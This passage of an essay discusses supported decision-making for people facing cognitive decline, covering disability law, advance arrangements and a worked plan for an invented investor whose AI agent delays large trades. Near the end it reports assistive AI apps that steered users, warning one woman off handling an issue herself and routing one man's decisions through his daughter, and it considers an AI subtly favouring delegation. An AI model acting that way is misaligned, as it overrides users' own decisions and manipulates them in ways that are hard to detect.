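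Businesses that build products on these models can also influence whether the AI suggests handing over. Anthropic lets them restrict what Claude discusses if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, although they can't remove some protections for users. A broker worried about complaints might tell the model never to comment on a customer's abilities, and the customer might not be able to see that instruction.

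## How can an AI help people make the decision themselves?

In supported decision-making, the person being helped still makes the choice. A daughter who reads her father's investment statement aloud, explains the fees and then does what he decides is supporting him. If she moves the money because she thinks it best, she is deciding for him. An AI assistant could easily slip from supporting someone into deciding for them, and disability law has the most developed rules for separating the two.

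### The legal roots

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and make decisions with legal effect, such as selling shares. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives the strictest official reading in *General comment No. 1* (2014). The committee says that poor decision-making skills never justify removing legal capacity, and that governments must replace guardianship with support. Supporters must follow the person's will and preferences, not their own view of the person's best interests. The person can end the support at any time, and safeguards against manipulation must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

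The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, lets others decide for someone who lacks capacity only under certain conditions. The UK government's *Draft MCA Code of Practice* (2022) summarises them. The government never adopted the draft, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, but the principles come from the Act itself. Everyone must presume that a person can decide until an assessment shows otherwise, and must take all practicable steps to help them decide before treating them as unable to. An unwise choice is not proof of incapacity. Anything done for someone who lacks capacity must be in their best interests and should restrict their freedom as little as possible.

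The Act's test applies to a specific decision at a specific time. A person lacks capacity if, even with help, an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice.

The UN committee rejects tests of this kind as discriminatory, and doubts that anyone can accurately assess how another person's mind works. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (Craigie, Alley and colleagues, 2025) traces the dispute to different ideas of what makes someone an agent. On the English view, a person needs certain mental skills to make a decision, whereas on the UN view will and preferences are enough and other people can supply the skills. On the UN view, an AI that did the arithmetic and explained the small print would be supplying a missing skill, much as glasses make up for poor sight.

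The UN view is harder to apply when someone's wishes conflict. Craigie and colleagues quote a Scottish review that found no agreed method for resolving such conflicts. The English approach also has a weakness, since a review of the Act found that the required support was rare in practice.

### What the principles would ask of an AI

The convention binds governments and the Act mainly concerns carers and professionals, so neither was written to regulate software. Their principles would still rule out much of what an AI might do after judging a user's competence.

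Being good at a task is different from being able to decide who should do it. A woman who misreads one fund statement in five may know this, know what an adviser costs, and still prefer to manage her own money. An AI's record of her errors can inform that decision, but it cannot show that she is unable to make it.

Capacity concerns one decision at one time, so an AI should not attach a general label such as "impaired" to someone's account. If someone makes mistakes with share options late on Tuesday, that is poor evidence about whether they can choose who pays the gas bill on Wednesday morning. Any note the AI keeps should name the task and the date, and it should expire.

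Since an unwise choice is not proof of incapacity, an AI also shouldn't count a refusal to hand over as a symptom.

An AI is better suited to the duty to help first. The draft code advises checking whether people have information on every option, including waiting to decide, whether simpler words or pictures would help, and whether they understand better at another time of day. An AI can do this patiently at any hour. The UN committee adds that support shouldn't depend on a capacity assessment, so the AI would offer plain explanations to everyone and wouldn't need to detect who is declining.

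### Ways to find out where one stands

A person could regularly test themselves in private and compare each result with their earlier ones instead of with other people's. The questions should resemble the real task, change each time so that familiarity doesn't raise the score, and be answered without help from an AI. In one test, investors who saw their own memory scores said they were more willing to consult an adviser, but this doesn't show that they would do so. Private checks also can't reveal relative decline.

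An AI can help people decide by doing the same task alongside them so they can compare results, if the task comes up often enough. Suppose a man pays 20 bills a month and gets 4% of them wrong, while an AI gets 1% wrong. He should write down his answer before seeing the AI's. Over a year of 240 bills, there will be about ten that only the AI gets right and about two that only he gets right. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The method fails for someone who makes one investment decision a year, and luck in the market would also hide which choice was better.

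Handing over one task at a time limits the damage from misjudging either the person's ability or the AI's. But this works only if the person can take the task back, which gets harder as unused skills fade. Someone who hands over their bills could still pay them unaided one month in six, to stay in practice and have a recent record of their own work. The UN committee wants support to build people's skills so that they can later manage with less support if they wish. An AI agent designed on that principle would make taking a task back as easy as handing it over.

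A second opinion helps most when the person has arranged it before there is a problem. One Australian family doctor interviewed for *Development of a Web-Based Resource to Support Driving Safety in Older Adults* could recall only one patient who had ever volunteered that perhaps they shouldn't be driving. The studies Dickerson and colleagues reviewed found that people often stop driving abruptly, in a crisis, and recommended that health professionals, rather than families, raise the subject early. The economist Christopher Tonetti, a researcher on the Vanguard survey, suggests that doctors could regularly screen people's ability to manage their finances (Walsh).

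Software can also lay out the choice. *The Advancing Understanding of Transportation Options (AUTO) study* describes a trial with 300 drivers aged 70 and over, each with a partner such as a relative. Half use a web page that sets out the risks and benefits of stopping driving and helps them work out what they value, and the others read ordinary information about driving. The main outcome is how conflicted people feel about the decision. A person can feel settled about a bad decision, so this outcome cannot show whether they stop at the right time.

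### Arrangements made in advance

The strongest advance arrangement is a power of attorney, in which a person names someone to act for them. A durable one stays in force if the person who made it later loses capacity (Greenberg, 2026, *Cognitive decline planning can't wait for the holiday table*). In England, an attorney can handle someone's money while that person still has capacity only if the document allows it and the person gives permission, and an attorney for health and welfare must wait until the person can't make the decision. These documents can go out of date. Ryan Flynn, a financial adviser, told Greenberg that the person a client named years ago may no longer be the best choice.

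A trusted contact has much less power. An American brokerage firm can call this person if it can't reach a client or worries about the client's health or possible exploitation, but the contact cannot trade or make decisions. Only 42% of investors say they have named one, and 81% of the rest don't recall anyone asking them to, so the figure seems to be low more because investors weren't asked than because they refused.

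In August 2026 FINRA (2026), which regulates American brokerage firms, proposed letting them use the more familiar name "emergency contact". It also proposed letting firms delay a transaction by up to 10 business days if they reasonably suspect fraud, whatever the customer's age, and raising the maximum hold for suspected exploitation of older or vulnerable adults from 55 to 145 business days, almost seven months. The 10-day delay fits the legal principles better because the firm has to judge the transaction, not the customer's mind. Losing access to one's own money for seven months is a serious harm if the suspicion is mistaken, although the longest holds would apply only where the authorities need more time to investigate.

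Drivers can sign an advance driving directive. Lewis Morgenstern, a neurologist who studied impaired drivers in Texas, told KFF Health News that he would sign one at 65, promising to stop driving when his children ask him to. These directives are rare. In a University of Michigan poll, only 16% of people aged 65 and over were familiar with them, and 54% of drivers that age had no plan for getting around if they could no longer drive. The directives are also weak. Fox News reports that the type naming someone to raise the subject isn't legally binding, and in an AARP study only 24% of older adults thought they would very likely follow their own directive.

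*When it is time to hang up the keys*, a toolkit for people with dementia and their carers, includes a letter to write in advance, with copies for the carer and a health professional. It also includes a letter in which a doctor explains why the person can't drive, for people who forget that they have had the conversation.

People could also leave an AI agent standing instructions, such as "If I pay a bill twice, show me. If it happens three months running, tell my daughter. Never move my savings without asking me." The closest evidence comes from *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, an interview study of professionals' views on assistive technology for people with dementia. Most of the professionals favoured asking people in advance what they would want. One suggested that a healthy person could say now whether they would be glad of a device that let others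 find them if they got lost in a forest.

An instruction to an agent is only a setting, however. If the user can easily delete it, it won't protect her if she later changes her mind. If she can't, the company controls access to her accounts. The company might also change or withdraw the product before the instruction takes effect, so she should give a copy to the person it names.

### Can people bind their later selves?

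Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Someone planning for cognitive decline may want a similar arrangement, because if she later objects to the plan, she may be unable to see the problem, or a fraudster may be telling her to cancel it. On this argument, holding her to the plan respects the choice she made when she understood it best.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on paternalism) argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape a whole life according to their own character. He thought someone with advanced dementia can no longer do that, so their earlier wishes should prevail. In a reply outlined by Craigie and colleagues, Agnieszka Jaworska puts less weight on having a plan for one's life and more on the capacity to value things. A man who can't manage a budget may still care intensely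 about buying his granddaughter's birthday present himself, and that gives others a reason to respect his choice.

A person whose competence has declined also has to live with the result of what she decided earlier. At that point she was guessing what decline would feel like, which is the kind of judgement Mill trusted least. She may have dreaded things that don't trouble her now, or set a threshold for delegating that turns out to be foolish.

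Two of the UN committee's rules can conflict. The committee says people should decide for themselves when an advance directive starts and stops, and write this into the directive, without anyone assessing their capacity. It also says they can end support at any time. If a woman writes that her later objections don't count and then objects, following one rule breaks the other.

I think the case for binding someone to her earlier plan is weak while she can still explain what the plan does and why she rejects it, and much stronger once she can't. In cases between these, the plan can bind her to a procedure, such as a week's wait and a second test, instead of an outcome. She can still get her way at the end, and a week is often long enough for someone to expose a scam.

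### An investor's plan

Helen, an invented investor, is 72 and has $400,000. She writes a plan with four parts.

- The test has 40 questions like those she faces as an investor, on matters such as comparing fees and spotting bogus offers. She takes it alone every six months and usually gets 36 right (90%).
- The threshold is 32 or fewer right, twice, with the second attempt two weeks after the first.
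- Her son is the named person. He learns that she has crossed the threshold but doesn't see her scores.
- Every second January she reviews the plan, and it lapses unless she renews it.

If she crosses the threshold, her AI agent will wait seven days before making any trade or transfer above $20,000, and will tell her son. Everything else carries on as before.

The table shows why she requires two low scores. It assumes that all the questions are equally hard and that luck on the two attempts is independent.

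| Helen's true accuracy | Chance of a low score on one attempt | Chance of two low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no decline) | 4% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 56% | 32% |
| 75% | 82% | 67% |

If one low score were enough to raise an alarm, she would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years without any decline. Requiring two low scores cuts that chance to about 3% but slows the response to a real decline. If her accuracy fell to 75%, two rounds of testing would have an 89% chance of detecting it, but a fall to 80% would go undetected for a year almost half the time.

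At 76, she scores 30 and then 31. She objects that she was tired both times and that her investments are up 9% this year.

The investment return is poor evidence, because most portfolios do well in a good year. The tiredness deserves more attention. If 5% of people in her position have fallen to 75% and the rest haven't declined, one low score would make the odds of decline about even, and two would make decline about 95% likely. But this assumes that chance affects each score independently. A new sleeping pill could lower both scores, in which case the decline is real but may be reversible, so she should see a doctor before making any permanent changes.

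The next step depends on whether she understands what she is rejecting. If she can explain the plan and what she might lose without it, and still wants to cancel, her objection is a decision like any other, even if her son thinks it unwise. Under English law, he then couldn't use a power of attorney over her money without her permission. The agent should remind her why she wrote the plan, keep to the seven-day wait she agreed to, and then cancel the plan. The wait would slow her down but not lock her out of her money, because she could still call her broker.

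The wait costs little. If the market moves by about 2% in a typical week, delaying a $20,000 trade by a week might gain or lose $400, while a fraudulent transfer could lose the full $20,000.

If she can't retain the explanation long enough to weigh it, and is surprised to hear of the plan each time her son raises it, a professional rather than the agent should decide whether she lacks capacity. The professional should assess her at her best time of day and give her any help she needs. If she does lack capacity for large investment decisions, a son with power of attorney may act in her best interests. The written plan is good evidence of her past wishes, and her objection is evidence of her present ones. He could take over the main portfolio and leave her $20,000 to trade as she likes, which restricts her less than taking everything.

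In the UN committee's view, the assessment shouldn't settle the matter. Her son would have to work out the best interpretation of her will and preferences, which might lead him to the same arrangement. The difference between the two approaches would matter more if she hated that arrangement.

### AI as a supporter

Researchers are only starting to test supported decision-making in controlled trials, with or without AI. *Project DECIDE II* (Athanasiadi, Thyrian and colleagues, 2025) describes a German trial for 150 people with dementia or a milder cognitive disorder. Trained nurses use plain language and priority cards to help one group decide whether to write instructions for their future care. The control group receives the usual home-based dementia care. Recruitment runs until January 2027. Such aids are popular with dementia researchers, but the team notes that clear evidence that they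 work is still missing.

A sister project is designing personalised chatbots to help people aged 65 and over think about end-of-life choices at home and explain them to their families. A chatbot may suit people who find it hard to raise the subject with a relative. The same approach could help someone like Helen draft her plan, though it is easier to draw out a person's views on resuscitation than a sensible threshold for a test.

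Meng and colleagues found that existing AI tools for people with cognitive impairment can steer their users. One app warned a woman not to handle an issue herself and to contact her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. Another app told a man to show its advice to his daughter, who read it and told him what to do. Both apps probably kept their users safe without helping them decide.

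The UN committee looks for undue influence in signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation by a supporter. An AI that always listed delegation first and described it most warmly would show few of these signs, so its subtler steering would be harder to catch. The committee also wants outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter who departs from the person's wishes. For an AI, that would require a record of its suggestions and the person's requests that the person could show to someone they trust.

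False reassurance is the opposite risk. If Helen's accuracy fell to 80%, she would still pass a round of testing 68% of the time, and a message that all was well could lead her to ignore her son's worries. When she passes, the agent should tell her that her score is within her usual range and that the test misses many moderate declines. A doctor in Meng's study praised a system that sometimes answers "I'm not sure".

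The last risk is that other people will see the scores. Falling test scores are health information, and a thief could use them to choose a target. Some of the apps in Meng's study could send abnormal readings directly to caregivers, and one man whose app warned him that it was recording said he didn't dare to tell it everything. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning for precision prevention of cognitive decline* lists caregivers' access to data and surveillance at home among the ethical concerns in dementia care. People who expect others to see their results may stop taking the tests or get help with the answers. Helen could reduce that risk by keeping her scores on her own device, so that her son receives only a message that she has crossed the threshold she set.
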